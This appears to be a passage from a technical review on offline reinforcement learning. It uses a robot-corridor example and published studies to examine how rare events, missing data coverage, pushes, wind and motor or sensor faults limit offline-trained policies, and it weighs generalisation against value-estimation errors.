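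The calculation also assumes that hazards occur independently at each step, which is often untrue of real hazards. Suppose the corridor floor is wet on one working day in 20, and the driver records 1,000 steps a day for ten days. The 10,000 steps cover only ten days on which the floor could have been wet, and the chance that none of them was wet is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Recording more steps on the same ten days would not change this.

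Nor does the formula apply to disturbances that were impossible during recording, for which p was zero.

### Missing mass

A real corridor has many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of jolt, each with its own landing place, and together they still happen once in 5,000 steps. A dataset of 100,000 steps would almost certainly contain the single kind of jolt in the earlier example. With 1,000 kinds, it would contain about 20 jolts, nearly all of different kinds, so about 98 per cent of the kinds would be missing.

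Statisticians measure what is left out by the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the outcomes that a sample does not contain. If outcome i has probability νᵢ, it is missing from N independent samples with probability (1 − νᵢ)^N. The expected missing mass is therefore

Σ νᵢ(1 − νᵢ)^N.

As in the rare-event formula, each term is small for very common outcomes, which are rarely missing, and for very rare ones, which add little probability. A term is largest when its outcome has probability 1/(N + 1), and this maximum is about 0.37/N when N is large.

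Rajaraman and colleagues use this idea to prove the result about incomplete records described earlier. They show that the expected missing mass of the expert's states, averaged over the time steps of an episode, is at most

4|S| / (9N),

where |S| is the number of states and N the number of recorded episodes. With 15 possible positions and 200 trips, a trip following the driver's policy would spend at most 3.3 per cent of its steps, on average, at positions the driver had not recorded at that time step.

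Two of their worst-case examples separate the effect of starting points from that of chance. In one, each episode stays in its starting state, where only the expert's action earns a reward. Most starting states are rare, each with probability 1/(N + 1). A learner that starts in a state missing from the data may earn nothing for all H steps, so the expected loss is of the order of |S|H/N. Knowing every starting and transition probability exactly would not help an imitator, because it could not infer the expert's action from them.

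In the other example, the expert's action leads to a new, randomly drawn state at every step, and any other action leads to a dead end where the learner earns nothing more. Each episode has H chances, rather than one, to reach an unrecorded state, and the loss grows to the order of |S|H²/N. Letting the learner run its own N episodes and ask the expert what to do does not reduce the loss below that order here, because the first wrong guess leads to the dead end, where the learner can't learn anything useful from the expert.

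Knowing the transition probabilities helps against chance, because a learner can work out how to correct some of its mistakes. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method for a deterministic expert whose loss is at most on the order of |S|H^1.5/N. With 50 states (|S|), 100 steps per episode (H), 10,000 episodes (N) and at most one point per step, |S|H²/N is 50 points and |S|H^1.5/N is 5, ignoring constant factors. The loss from unrecorded starts, |S|H/N, is only half a point.

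Missing mass can also be estimated from the data. A standard method, Good-Turing estimation, uses the share of samples that are the only one of their kind. If 12 of the 200 recorded trips began at a position where no other trip began, about 6 per cent of future trips should begin somewhere new. The estimate assumes that deployment resembles the recording. Continuous readings have to be grouped first, because otherwise every start would be unique and the estimate would be 100 per cent.

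### Why more of the same data helps slowly

By the rule of three, a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one jolt takes about 15,000 steps when p is 1/5,000. But the first recorded jolt will probably happen near the centre and land the robot around 1.7. On a smooth floor, the fatal jolts are those that start beyond 0.6 and push the robot outwards. If left and right jolts are equally likely, a fatal one happens about once in 170,000 steps. A 95 per cent chance of recording one therefore takes about 510,000 steps, or more than 10,000 trips, and in nearly all of them the robot drives normally near the centre. Deliberately starting the robot at 2.1 provides data from there on the first trip.

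A network may handle a state that is not in the data. For example, the driver steers −1.7 after a jolt to 1.7. A network that learns from this to steer harder at larger offsets may also cope with an offset of 2.1. But it may learn nothing about the left side unless it also learns that the corridor is symmetric. How quickly more data helps therefore depends on how well the network generalises, which the formulas for separate states do not account for.

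The formulas also assume a limited number of states. Many real hazards have a long tail, with a few common kinds and endlessly many rarer ones. If the probability of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i², the missing mass is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes about four times as many records and reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many.

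Even a small missing mass can matter in a large deployment. If the missing mass is 0.1 per cent per step, a fleet that drives a million steps will spend about a thousand of them, on average, in unrecorded states.

### Evidence from environments with real randomness

The most familiar benchmarks hardly test the effects of new starting points and chance. In D4RL's running, hopping and walking tasks, the only randomness in the environment is a small variation in the starting pose, so a policy can score 100 without encountering a rare event or an unusual start. WebShop tests unfamiliar starts much more than chance, because it has new instructions but works the same way for all of them.

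In the Procgen game Chaser, the player shares a maze with several moving characters whose actions it cannot predict, so two episodes on the same level can soon look quite different. Mediratta and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 recorded episodes from a single level and tested them on that same level, so the policies faced no new layouts. On most games, the methods trained on expert data did about as well as the online expert. On Chaser, most methods scored below the average of their own dataset, with both expert and mixed data.

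Mediratta and colleagues attribute this to coverage, arguing that random environments need much more data because the player might reach many more states. Their explanation is plausible and follows from the missing-mass argument. But they did not measure how many unrecorded states the policies visited, or test a version of Chaser with predictable opponents.

Chance can also mislead a learner without taking it to new states. Suppose the driver in the level corridor once went straight at +30 and skidded back to the centre line by luck. A method that looks for actions followed by high rewards may then favour going straight at +30. Earlier studies cited by Mediratta and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning and sequence models can struggle in random environments. Lucky records like this could explain some of the failure on Chaser. More data would help with that too, by showing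 how the same action usually turns out.

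## What do wind, pushes and human interference do to an offline-trained policy?

Recording more trips of the same kind doesn't help against perturbations, which take several forms. Somebody may shove the robot once, or a fan may blow on it for the whole trip. A motor may wear out, so the robot steers less than the policy commands, or a sensor may slip, so the policy receives the wrong offset. Any of these can end in a crash, but not all of them take the robot straight to an unfamiliar state.

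We can compare them in the sloping corridor. As before, one unit is 30 cm, and the policy copies the driver's action, u = −x, when x is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, it repeats its action at the nearest edge. We leave out the bumps at first.

### A shove and a steady wind

A shove changes only the robot's position, and only once. It may put the robot in a real OOD state, but the floor and the motor still behave as they did in the recordings. With the dividing line at 2, a robot on the centre line survives any shove of less than 60 cm.

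A steady wind keeps acting. Suppose it moves the robot c units to the right at every step:

x′ = 1.5x + u + c.

In states the data covers, the policy steers −x, so x′ = 0.5x + c. The robot stops drifting when x′ = x, which happens at x = 2c.

With c = 0.4, or 12 cm per step, a robot that starts on the centre line passes through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and settles at 0.8, without ever leaving the data. With c = 0.6 it would have to settle at 1.2, but the policy doesn't steer harder than 1, so the robot passes through 0.6, 0.9, 1.05, 1.18, 1.36, 1.64 and 2.07 and hits the wall on the eighth step. The outcome changes at c = 0.5, where the settling point reaches the edge of the data.

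If the stronger wind is only a gust, whether the robot recovers depends on how long the gust lasts. After six steps the robot is at 1.64, and the policy brings it back if the wind stops then. After seven steps it is at 2.07, just past the dividing line, and even if the wind stops then, the robot hits the wall six steps later.

The weaker wind also does damage, although the robot stays in familiar positions. Beyond 1, the policy steers −1, so x′ = 1.5x − 1 + c, and the dividing line is at 2 − 2c. With c = 0.4, the line falls from 2 to 1.2. If somebody shoves the robot to 1.4 in still air, it moves to 1.1 and then 0.65, but in the wind it moves to 1.5, 1.65, 1.88 and 2.21 and then into the wall. The robot also starts closer to the line, because it rests at 0.8 instead of 0, so the shove it can survive shrinks from 60 cm to 12 cm. From 0.8, even one ordinary bump in ten carries the robot past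 1.2.

The policy can't steer against the wind because it receives only the offset, which doesn't show whether the wind is blowing. Staying on the centre line would take a steering command of −0.4 at x = 0, where the driver always went straight, so the right response is an OOD action. A strict limit on actions, which protects the robot from steering commands with overestimated values, would also rule out this one.

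### A weak motor and a faulty sensor

Now suppose the air is still but the motor delivers only 70 per cent of the steering that the policy commands. Within the range covered by the data, x′ = 1.5x − 0.7x = 0.8x. The robot still returns to the centre, but it loses a fifth of its offset at each step instead of half. This creates no unfamiliar states on a smooth floor, but it does with the usual bumps, because a robot at 1 can now reach 1.3 in one step. If the motor drops to half strength, offsets stop shrinking, and below half strength they grow.

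A faulty sensor can give the policy a strange input in a familiar state, as with the earlier false reading of +50 cm, or a familiar input in a strange state. If the sensor reads 0.6 units (18 cm) too far to the left, the policy steers −(x − 0.6), which gives x′ = 0.5x + 0.6, the same equation as for the stronger wind. The robot settles at 1.2, outside the data, while the sensor reads a familiar 0.6. The robot doesn't crash, because the policy steers harder as the reading grows, up to a reading of 1, but a check on the readings would not detect the problem.

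The table compares milder versions of these faults, still on a smooth floor.

| Lasting disturbance | Where the robot rests | Dividing line on the right | Shove to the right that it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | Under 60 cm |
| Wind of 12 cm per step | 0.8 | 1.2 | Under 12 cm |
| Motor at 70 per cent | 0 | 1.4 | Under 42 cm |
| Sensor reads 12 cm too far left | 0.8 | 2 | Under 36 cm |

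These faults make a later shove more dangerous, even though none of them alone takes the robot outside its training data. A test that applies one disturbance at a time would miss this effect.

### Random actions in place of a push

In *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) trained policies on D4RL's medium-expert data. They then made three simulated robots take random actions for 5, 10 or 20 steps, to imitate an external force knocking a robot into an unfamiliar state. The table gives average scores over four training runs for CQL and for their own method, OSR, which trains a policy to return to recorded states.

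| Robot | Method | Undisturbed | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 62.4 | 56.2 | 52.9 | 42.1 |
| HalfCheetah | OSR | 94.7 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| Hopper | CQL | 111.0 | 110.4 | 97.3 | 54.4 |
| Hopper | OSR | 113.1 | 111.4 | 109.2 | 106.1 |
| Walker2d | CQL | 98.7 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 52.0 |
| Walker2d | OSR | 114.3 | 113.3 | 113.2 | 110.1 |

At the largest setting, CQL lost 32.5 per cent of its score on HalfCheetah and 51.0 per cent on Hopper, while OSR lost 3.2 and 6.2 per cent. SDC, an earlier method with the same aim as OSR, lost 17.8 and 20.9 per cent. On Hopper, CQL lost little of its score after five random steps but half of it after 20, a pattern that resembles the gust in the corridor.

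The paper wrongly gives CQL's loss on Walker2d after five steps as 47.3 per cent. The score fell from 98.7 to 81.1, a loss of about 18 per cent. The loss after 20 steps is 47.3 per cent, so this is probably a copying error.

It is also unclear whether the random actions were added to the policy's commands or replaced them. Jiang and colleagues give their magnitude as 0.001, while these robots accept commands between −1 and 1. Adding noise that small should hardly matter. If the random actions replaced the commands, the motors received almost nothing and the robot went limp, which would fit the results better. Twenty steps in that state last about 0.16 seconds on Hopper and Walker2d and a full second on HalfCheetah.

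Mao and colleagues added much stronger noise, with a magnitude of 0.5, to the policy's actions for a varying number of steps per episode. They compared TD3+BC, CQL, SDC and their own SCAS over five training runs. SCAS scored highest at every level of disturbance, and its score dropped less than the others' did. The results appear only as curves, so the exact drops aren't available.

These runs did not include OSR, so they can't confirm its small losses. Mao and colleagues retrained OSR on the same medium-expert data for a comparison without disturbances. It scored 63.7 on HalfCheetah and 78.9 on Hopper, compared with the 94.7 and 113.1 that Jiang and colleagues report. OSR's apparent robustness may therefore depend on tuning that Mao and colleagues didn't reproduce.

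Both tests disturb the robot's actions without applying an outside force, so they can't reproduce every effect of a push. For example, a push can change the path of Hopper's centre of mass while it is in the air, which no joint movement can do. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d also move only within a vertical plane, so they can't be pushed sideways in these simulations.

A supplementary test by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to a single displacement. They trained a generator to produce realistic states that would confuse the behaviour policy as much as possible, then started the robots in those states under ordinary physics. CQL recovered from 33.8 per cent of them on HalfCheetah, 39.1 per cent on Hopper and 12.6 per cent on Walker2d, while OSR recovered from 69.9, 88.8 and 32.4 per cent. They also show OSR failing to recover on Walker2d after 100 random steps, which they explain by the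 lack of information in the data about how to return from so far away.

### Why protection against bad sensors may not help

Jiang and colleagues also ran the random-action test on RORL, an offline method that trains the policy and its value estimates to change little when the state changes slightly. RORL did well after five steps, but after 20 it lost 48 per cent of its score on HalfCheetah. The paper seems to have swapped the rows for Hopper and Walker2d. If so, RORL lost 59 per cent on Hopper and 45 per cent on Walker2d.

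Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* that this kind of smoothing depends on the assumption that a small change in the input should not call for a very different action. That is reasonable if the sensor is wrong and the robot hasn't moved, but a robot that really has moved may need a different action.

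The two aims conflict on the sloping floor. If we make the policy half as sensitive to its input, so that it steers −0.5x, a false reading causes only half as much unwanted steering. But x′ becomes 1.5x − 0.5x = x, so the robot no longer corrects a real offset.

Policies still need protection against sensor errors, which can greatly reduce performance even when nothing touches the robot. Jiang and colleagues tested policies trained on medium data against an attacker who alters the observations to make the policy choose actions with low estimated values. Hopper's score fell from 102.8 to 46.2 with RORL and from 103.5 to 49.4 with a version of OSR, even though both had trained with enlarged noise.

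### Motors that respond too weakly or too strongly

Ayabe and colleagues simulated faulty motors by multiplying the command to each joint by a factor that stayed fixed for the whole episode. The factors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and from 0.5 to 1.5 for Ant, a four-legged robot. In the random condition, they drew each factor uniformly from its range. In the adversarial condition, they used a search procedure called differential evolution to generate fault patterns over 30 generations, keeping those that most reduced the robot's average reward.

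They trained three offline methods (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL) on expert data and compared them with three online ones (PPO, SAC and TD3) over 1,000 episodes per condition. These are average total rewards for each group of three:

| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Adversarial faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
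| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are significantly more vulnerable than online ones to both random and adversarial faults. The adversarial results on HalfCheetah and Ant strongly support this, but the rest of the table is less clear. Random faults reduced the offline policies' reward by 28 to 36 per cent and the online policies' reward by 17 to 33 per cent, not a large difference, and on HalfCheetah the offline policies still earned more than the online ones. On Hopper, adversarial faults reduced both groups' reward by about 85 per cent.

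In their next experiment, Ayabe and colleagues trained the offline methods on HalfCheetah data from a less skilled policy. The average reward fell from 5,536 without faults to 3,281 with adversarial ones, a loss of 41 per cent, almost the same as the online policies' 42 per cent. They attribute the improvement to the wider range of states and actions in the medium data. But these policies also earned only about half as much without faults as those trained on expert data, mostly because they ran more slowly, and a slower gait may leave more room for error. The online policies were also slower than the expert. Separating the two explanations would require varying the coverage of the data while keeping the speed of the recorded gait fixed.

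Random changes to the recorded actions in the expert data before training made little difference. Adversarial changes ruined the policies even when the motors worked properly, cutting the average reward on HalfCheetah from 10,814 to 857.

In the corridor example, one of the driver's records has steering −0.8 at 0.8 leading to 0.4. If we reduce the recorded action by 30 per cent but leave the outcome alone, the new record has steering −0.56 leading to 0.4. A policy trained on such records learns to steer −0.7x, which is weaker than the driver's steering, although a weak motor calls for stronger commands. If the motor then delivers only 70 per cent of that command, the robot gets −0.49x, and x′ = 1.01x, so its offset slowly grows. With the same motor, the original policy would have reduced the offset by a fifth at every step.

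Data collected while driving with the weak motor would be useful because they would show that a command of about −1.14 at 0.8 leads to 0.4. Ayabe and colleagues make the same point about their altered datasets, which contained the disturbed actions but not their consequences.

### Practising with the fault

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) let the policy collect that experience itself. They trained it offline with TD3+BC on expert data. They then removed the penalty for departing from recorded actions and trained it in the simulator for a million steps, with adversarial faults in some episodes.

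The table gives D4RL scores under newly generated adversarial faults, averaged over five runs. The third column is a control that shows how much practice helps when the motors work normally.

| Robot | Offline only | Then practice without faults | Then practice with faults | Online from scratch with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 | 16.7 | 83.5 | 57.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 | 27.6 |
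| Ant | −21.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 | 24.0 |

Ordinary practice hardly helped on Hopper, so the improvement there must come from exposure to the faults. On HalfCheetah, ordinary practice provided about two thirds of the gain.

Gaining robustness lowered some robots' scores in fault-free conditions. Hopper's fell from 111.1 to 84.3 and HalfCheetah's from 96.6 to 89.7, while Ant's rose from 119.9 to 130.0. Ayabe and colleagues reduced these losses by making faults more frequent when the policy was improving and less frequent when it was getting worse. After three million steps with this method, Hopper scored 97.5 without faults and 81.5 with adversarial ones, and Ant scored 130.8 and 118.5.

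They also explain why offline training alone can't be expected to produce such policies. Training limits how far the policy can move from the behaviour policy, which can rule out the actions needed to cope with a fault. Undisturbed data also give no reason to choose those actions. At the edge of the corridor data, for example, a robot with its motor at 70 per cent strength needs a command of −1.43 to do what the driver did with −1. The argument doesn't apply to every dataset. If the driver had sometimes corrected that sharply with a weak motor, an offline learner could have learned to do the same.

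After this practice, the policies are no longer purely offline. The method also requires a simulator, or a robot that can withstand falls, and a rough idea of what kind of fault to expect. Ayabe and colleagues studied only faults that scale each command by a constant, and note that delays and motors that reach their maximum force would need a different formulation.

### Forces on the body

Few tests that push on a simulated body involve offline learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) describes one in which a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to reach a fixed point while an unknown force acts on its body. The force varies as a sine wave with added random noise, and it counts as a perturbation only if it was absent from the recorded training data. The paper compares a new offline method with CQL and PPO, and finds that adding some protection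 against disturbances improves performance up to a point.

*Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests how well a simulated legged robot withstands pushes. While the robot walks at 0.3 metres per second, a force of 50 to 300 newtons pushes its trunk for a tenth of a second at a random moment. The robot passes if it is still walking at the end of five seconds. Training included pushes of up to 150 newtons, and the controller that did best within that range was not the best above it. Good performance against pushes like those in training may therefore not carry over to stronger ones.

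*ADP* (2026) also measures a humanoid robot's recovery time, and reports an average 47.9 per cent shorter than with an earlier method, AMP. It includes a demonstration of a real robot staying upright under repeated pushes. Neither paper presents its controller as offline reinforcement learning.

Research on drones in wind also relies on training in wind, mostly in simulation. In *WAND* (2026), a quadrotor flies between dense obstacles in constant, turbulent, gusty or mixed wind. A policy trained only to navigate reached its goal substantially less often in wind, even though its training had included wind. Adding a second network that compensates for the disturbance improved the results. In the corridor, the equivalent would be to estimate c and add −c to the steering, which would bring the robot back to the centre line.

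Recording some windy trips may not be enough for an offline learner. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) warns that methods that learn from stored experience can misjudge values when the data mixes wind conditions. The paper gives this as a reason for choosing PPO but doesn't test it. Going straight from the centre line leaves our robot at 0 in still air and at 0.4 in the wind. Unless the records include the wind, or enough recent history to infer it, the learner can't tell which of these outcomes to expect from the same state and action.

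*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a real drone recovered to a stable hover from awkward starting angles. The drone was also tested in wind and with an extra load. Its policy was trained in simulation and transferred to the drone without further learning. The paper attributes part of the success to a conventional low-level controller that corrects for differences between the simulated and the real drone.

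### People and robot arms

The usual disturbance in robot-arm tasks is a person moving something. If someone drags away the block that a robot is pushing, the state changes just as it would if they had moved the robot, because the state includes the block. If the person holds on to the block, they apply a lasting force.

Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually adapt these models to a task by plain imitation, which can leave them fragile. In *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior* (2026), a real arm running a model adapted this way put an object in a box under ordinary conditions, but failed when the experimenters changed the position of the object, the arm or the box. A model trained with a modified form of imitation, which also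 accepts actions close to the demonstrated one, succeeded in all three cases. This is weaker evidence about a push halfway through a task, because the paper illustrates these outcomes with individual runs and the changes affect the task's set-up.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, compare imitation with offline reinforcement learning under mid-task disturbances. In simulation, they force the gripper open after it has grasped an object, shift the arm as it approaches a drawer, or add noise to the robot's actions. OGPO divides each recording into stages wherever the gripper opens or closes, rewards progress towards the end of each stage, and gives more weight to recorded actions that led to more progress than expected. In the paper's examples, the imitation model failed after the gripper opened or the arm shifted, while the OGPO model went back and finished the task. They report that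 OGPO was more robust overall. Some of the benefit may come from extra data, because OGPO can also learn from failed recordings, which plain imitation leaves out.

*RobustVLA* (2025) gives a less favourable comparison on a related set of simulated tasks. With random noise on every action, the best offline reinforcement-learning model succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the best imitation model 53.5 per cent. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and disturbances differ. A policy that has learned which stage to return to can benefit from that knowledge after a single slip, but it has less chance to use it under constant noise.

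The most impressive results on physical robots come from *RL-100* (2025), in which people interfered with robot arms during tasks. They pulled and dragged a towel the robot was folding, twisted against it for up to four seconds while it unscrewed a nut, dragged a block it was pushing, and pushed and tapped during box folding. The robot had not been trained with any of this interference, but it succeeded in 90 per cent of the towel trials and all of the others, averaging 96 per cent over five tests.

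How much offline learning contributed is unclear. The robot first imitated human demonstrations, then went through several rounds of offline reinforcement learning, and finally practised online. It also gathered about 566 new attempts per task between the offline rounds, so even that stage did not use a fixed dataset. In undisturbed trials, the better of two imitation methods succeeded 67.8 per cent of the time on average, the policy after the offline rounds 91.8 per cent, and the final policy every time. But *RL-100* reports no disturbed trials for the imitation methods, so there is no imitation result to compare with the 96 per cent.

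The tasks may also be easier to recover from than walking or flying. A towel stays where it is while the robot tries again, but Hopper has only a fraction of a second before it falls. None of these physical tests, on drones, humanoids or arms, used a policy trained only by offline reinforcement learning.

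## How much do unfamiliar states limit performance in practice?

Tests that shove a robot or delete part of a maze put the policy in an unfamiliar state on purpose, so they don't measure how often a policy meets such states in ordinary use, or how much reward it loses there compared with what it loses to its other faults. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) come closest to an answer in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They consider three possible causes of poor performance: an inaccurate Q-function, a policy that makes poor use of the Q-function, and a policy that acts badly in the states it meets in deployment.

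They began with the first two causes. In 15,488 training runs across eight simulated environments, they varied the amount of data for the Q-function and the policy separately to see which limited the score. They also turned the same Q-functions into policies in different ways, including IQL's weighted imitation of recorded actions (weighted cloning) and the main alternative, a method close to TD3+BC.

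The alternative matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task, with values learned the same way, the alternative scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99. How the policy used the values often mattered more than how the values were learned. The exception was a large AntMaze task with rare rewards and long routes, where policies scored between 12 and 24 with IQL's values and zero with a simpler method's values.

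### Three distances from an expert

To study the remaining cause, Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's action π(s) is from an expert's action π*(s):

E[(π(s) − π*(s))²].

They averaged this squared distance over three sets of states. The *training distance* uses recorded states from the 95 per cent of trajectories that the policy trained on. The *validation distance* uses recorded states from the other 5 per cent. The *evaluation distance* uses the states that the policy visits when it runs.

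They trained IQL on six D4RL tasks, with eight random seeds per task. Two were AntMaze tasks, one had a robot arm doing kitchen chores such as opening a microwave, and three had a robotic hand handling a pen, a hammer or a door. After 500,000 or a million steps of offline training, each policy kept learning while acting in the simulator, up to two million steps in total.

In many of the tasks, this practice reduced only the evaluation distance, and the training and validation distances often didn't change at all. The evaluation distance was also the best predictor of the policy's returns. Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already learn a policy that is about as good as they can achieve on recorded states, and that performance often depends mainly on how the policy generalises to the states it visits.

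The three corridor policies that copy the driver perfectly between −1 and 1 show how this could happen. All three have zero training and validation distance from the driver, so only the evaluation distance can distinguish them.

A smaller experiment in the same paper supports the same point without giving the policies further practice. Park and colleagues trained two cloning policies on the same maze data, but gave one the robot's position as two coordinates and the other the same information as 64 numbers. The two policies had nearly identical training and validation distances, but very different evaluation distances and scores. Neither policy used a Q-function, so value errors can't explain the gap.

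### What the evaluation distance leaves open

A large evaluation distance doesn't prove that a policy met unfamiliar states. Suppose that 20 of the driver's 200 trips in the level corridor began at +30. The driver spent two steps there on average, so about 40 of the 10,000 records come from +30. A policy whose only mistake is to go straight at +30 is wrong in 0.4 per cent of the recorded states. In deployment, it stays at +30 throughout every trip that starts there, so it is wrong in 10 per cent of its steps. The error is 25 times as common in deployment as in the records, even though the data contains every state the robot visits.

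An action's distance from the expert's action doesn't determine how much reward is lost. Suppose the robot is at 2.1 on the sloping floor, where the driver's rule would steer −2.1. Steering −1 and steering −3.2 both differ from that by 1.1. Steering −1 takes the robot to 2.15, and the policy that repeats its edge action then drifts into the wall. Steering −3.2 takes the robot to −0.05, which is closer to the centre than the driver's own action would take it.

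*A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents* (Fu, Wu and Boulet, 2022) had already found that the best-scoring policies' actions were often no closer to an expert's than those of lower-scoring policies, and sometimes further away. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the paper compared the actions five policies chose in the same states. The highest scorer, the model-based method COMBO, chose the best of the five actions in 41 per cent of states and the worst in 33 per cent. However, the test states were fixed, so this result doesn't contradict the claim that a policy's distance from the expert's actions predicts its score when measured on the states the policy itself visits.

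Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be misleading when several very different actions are equally good, or when the expert isn't good enough. They still report a strong correlation between evaluation distance and performance. Some of that correlation is expected, because a robot that gets stuck earns little reward and also spends many steps in states where it acts badly.

During the practice stage, IQL also kept updating its Q-function with the new experience, not just its policy, so some of the improvement may have come from better values in newly visited states. The distances on recorded states may have stayed flat partly because the policy was trained with weighted cloning, which the first half of the study had found to make poor use of values.

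A similar gap may arise in software agents that operate graphical interfaces. *GUI-Libra* (2026) explains that such an agent can match more of the recorded actions while its success rate stays flat or falls, because its failures come from states that are rare or absent in the data. It adds that several actions may be valid in the same state, so matching the recorded one is an unreliable measure of correctness even in familiar states.

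Other versions of the measure are even weaker. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) measures how far two methods' actions are from an expert's on HalfCheetah states that the expert visited, which are mostly unlike the methods' training data. The distances are 0.458 and 0.462 with one training set, and 0.560 and 0.582 with another. The gaps between the methods are small, and the states come from the expert rather than from running either policy.

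### Wider data and adjustments in deployment

Park and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to train on data that cover more states. They collected datasets from expert policies with different amounts of random noise in their actions. Noisier data contain worse actions but cover more states. On a large maze and the pen task, policies trained on the noisier data generally did better. Park and colleagues therefore advise people who can choose their data to prioritize coverage over quality, particularly around the states that a good policy is likely to visit.

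Suppose the driver's steering in the sloping corridor varies randomly by up to 0.3 on either side of −x. The robot can then drift as far as 1.6 from the centre, instead of 1. The driver loses roughly a sixth more points per step, but a policy that learns the average steering over this wider range has an edge action of −1.6. Its dividing line moves from 2 to 3.2, which is beyond the wall, so on a smooth floor the robot recovers from anywhere in the corridor.

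The other remedy changes the policy's actions during deployment. On-the-fly policy extraction, or OPEX, shifts each action a little in the direction that raises the learned Q-value most:

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s, a),

where β sets the size of the shift. It takes one extra line of code and no further training. Test-time training, or TTT, instead goes on updating the policy itself to raise Q-values in the states it visits, while a penalty keeps it close to the original policy. The Q-function stays fixed in both methods. Across eight tasks with eight seeds each, OPEX and TTT improved on plain IQL in many cases, often by a wide margin.

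Both methods depend on the Q-function being right about which way to move. The original driver's data fit the estimate Q = −6|x| + c(u + x) equally well for any c. If c is −2 and β is 0.1, OPEX adds 0.2 of left steering everywhere. This moves the dividing line on the right out from 2 to 2.4 and the one on the left in from −2 to −1.6. The noisier driver's data would show that steering towards the centre raises the total reward. With the correct values, OPEX adds 0.6 of steering towards the centre on either side, which is enough for the robot to recover from 2.2. The two remedies therefore work best together, as long as the Q-function extrapolates correctly.

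OPEX adjusts actions in familiar states as well as unfamiliar ones, so its gains don't clearly show how much unfamiliar states limit performance. The underlying policies were trained by weighted cloning, and OPEX may have improved them by using some of the value information that cloning left unused. Applying OPEX only in familiar states, and then only in unfamiliar ones, would separate the two effects. The best β ranged from 0.0003 on the kitchen task to 1 on two others, and someone with only a dataset can't easily tell which value to use. TTT needs at least a million further training steps, so it is better suited to simulators than to real settings such as hospitals.

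In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea of using values in deployment on 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, with ten seeds each. Their policy generates an action gradually from random noise, and a fixed Q-function guides every stage of that process. This performed slightly better than the best method that trains the policy to seek reward, and significantly better than adjusting only the finished action, which is close to what OPEX does. The results support using values in deployment, but the team didn't measure how familiar the visited states were. The quality of the values still mattered, since performance improved considerably when they replaced IQL's Q-function with one from a stronger method.

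Weltevrede and colleagues found that generalisation can also improve when values are turned into a policy. In their robot-arm task with circular symmetry, one approach added rotated copies of the data and trained as usual. Another approach, which required the policy to give consistent actions for rotated versions of the same state, improved performance at new angles the most.

### The case for value errors

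The older view is that errors in the Q-function are the main limit. *SMAC* (2026) still describes them as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome, because training can overrate unseen actions. This contradicts Park and colleagues less than it seems to, because the IQL policies in their experiment never evaluate unseen actions during offline training and so avoid the worst of that problem. Once a method stops Q-values from diverging, something else can become the main limit.

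A Q-function's accuracy also predicts its policy's score poorly. Fu and colleagues tested how well Q-functions from four methods ranked different actions in the same state, using an agent trained online as the reference. Across nine datasets, the average correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Many of the best-scoring policies had Q-functions with correlations near zero.

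However, value errors become harder to avoid as tasks get longer. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tried to remove unfamiliar states from the problem. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four difficult simulated tasks and left out test goals that might require generalising beyond the data. They also checked that standard methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from the same source. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the full-sized tasks, and all four failed completely on a task that involved moving eight cubes. Using networks up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem.

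Even a billion transitions can't contain every state of the cube task. If each of the eight cubes could be in only 20 places, there would be about five billion arrangements. The policy therefore had to generalise to new arrangements, although these resembled the recorded ones.

A simpler experiment in the 2025 paper avoids this difficulty. It uses a "combination lock", a row of states in which one of two actions leads forward and the other returns the agent to the start. The data cover every state and action, so none is unfamiliar. As the row grew longer, the performance of standard Q-learning, which looks one step ahead, fell faster than that of a version that looks 64 steps ahead. The one-step version's Q-values were also much less accurate, even though both versions fitted their own training targets about equally well.

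Small errors accumulate from one estimate to the next. If every update adds an error of 0.1 points in the same direction, the error reaches about 410 points over a row of 4,096 states. If each update instead looks 64 steps ahead, covering the row takes only 64 updates, and the error is 6.4 points.

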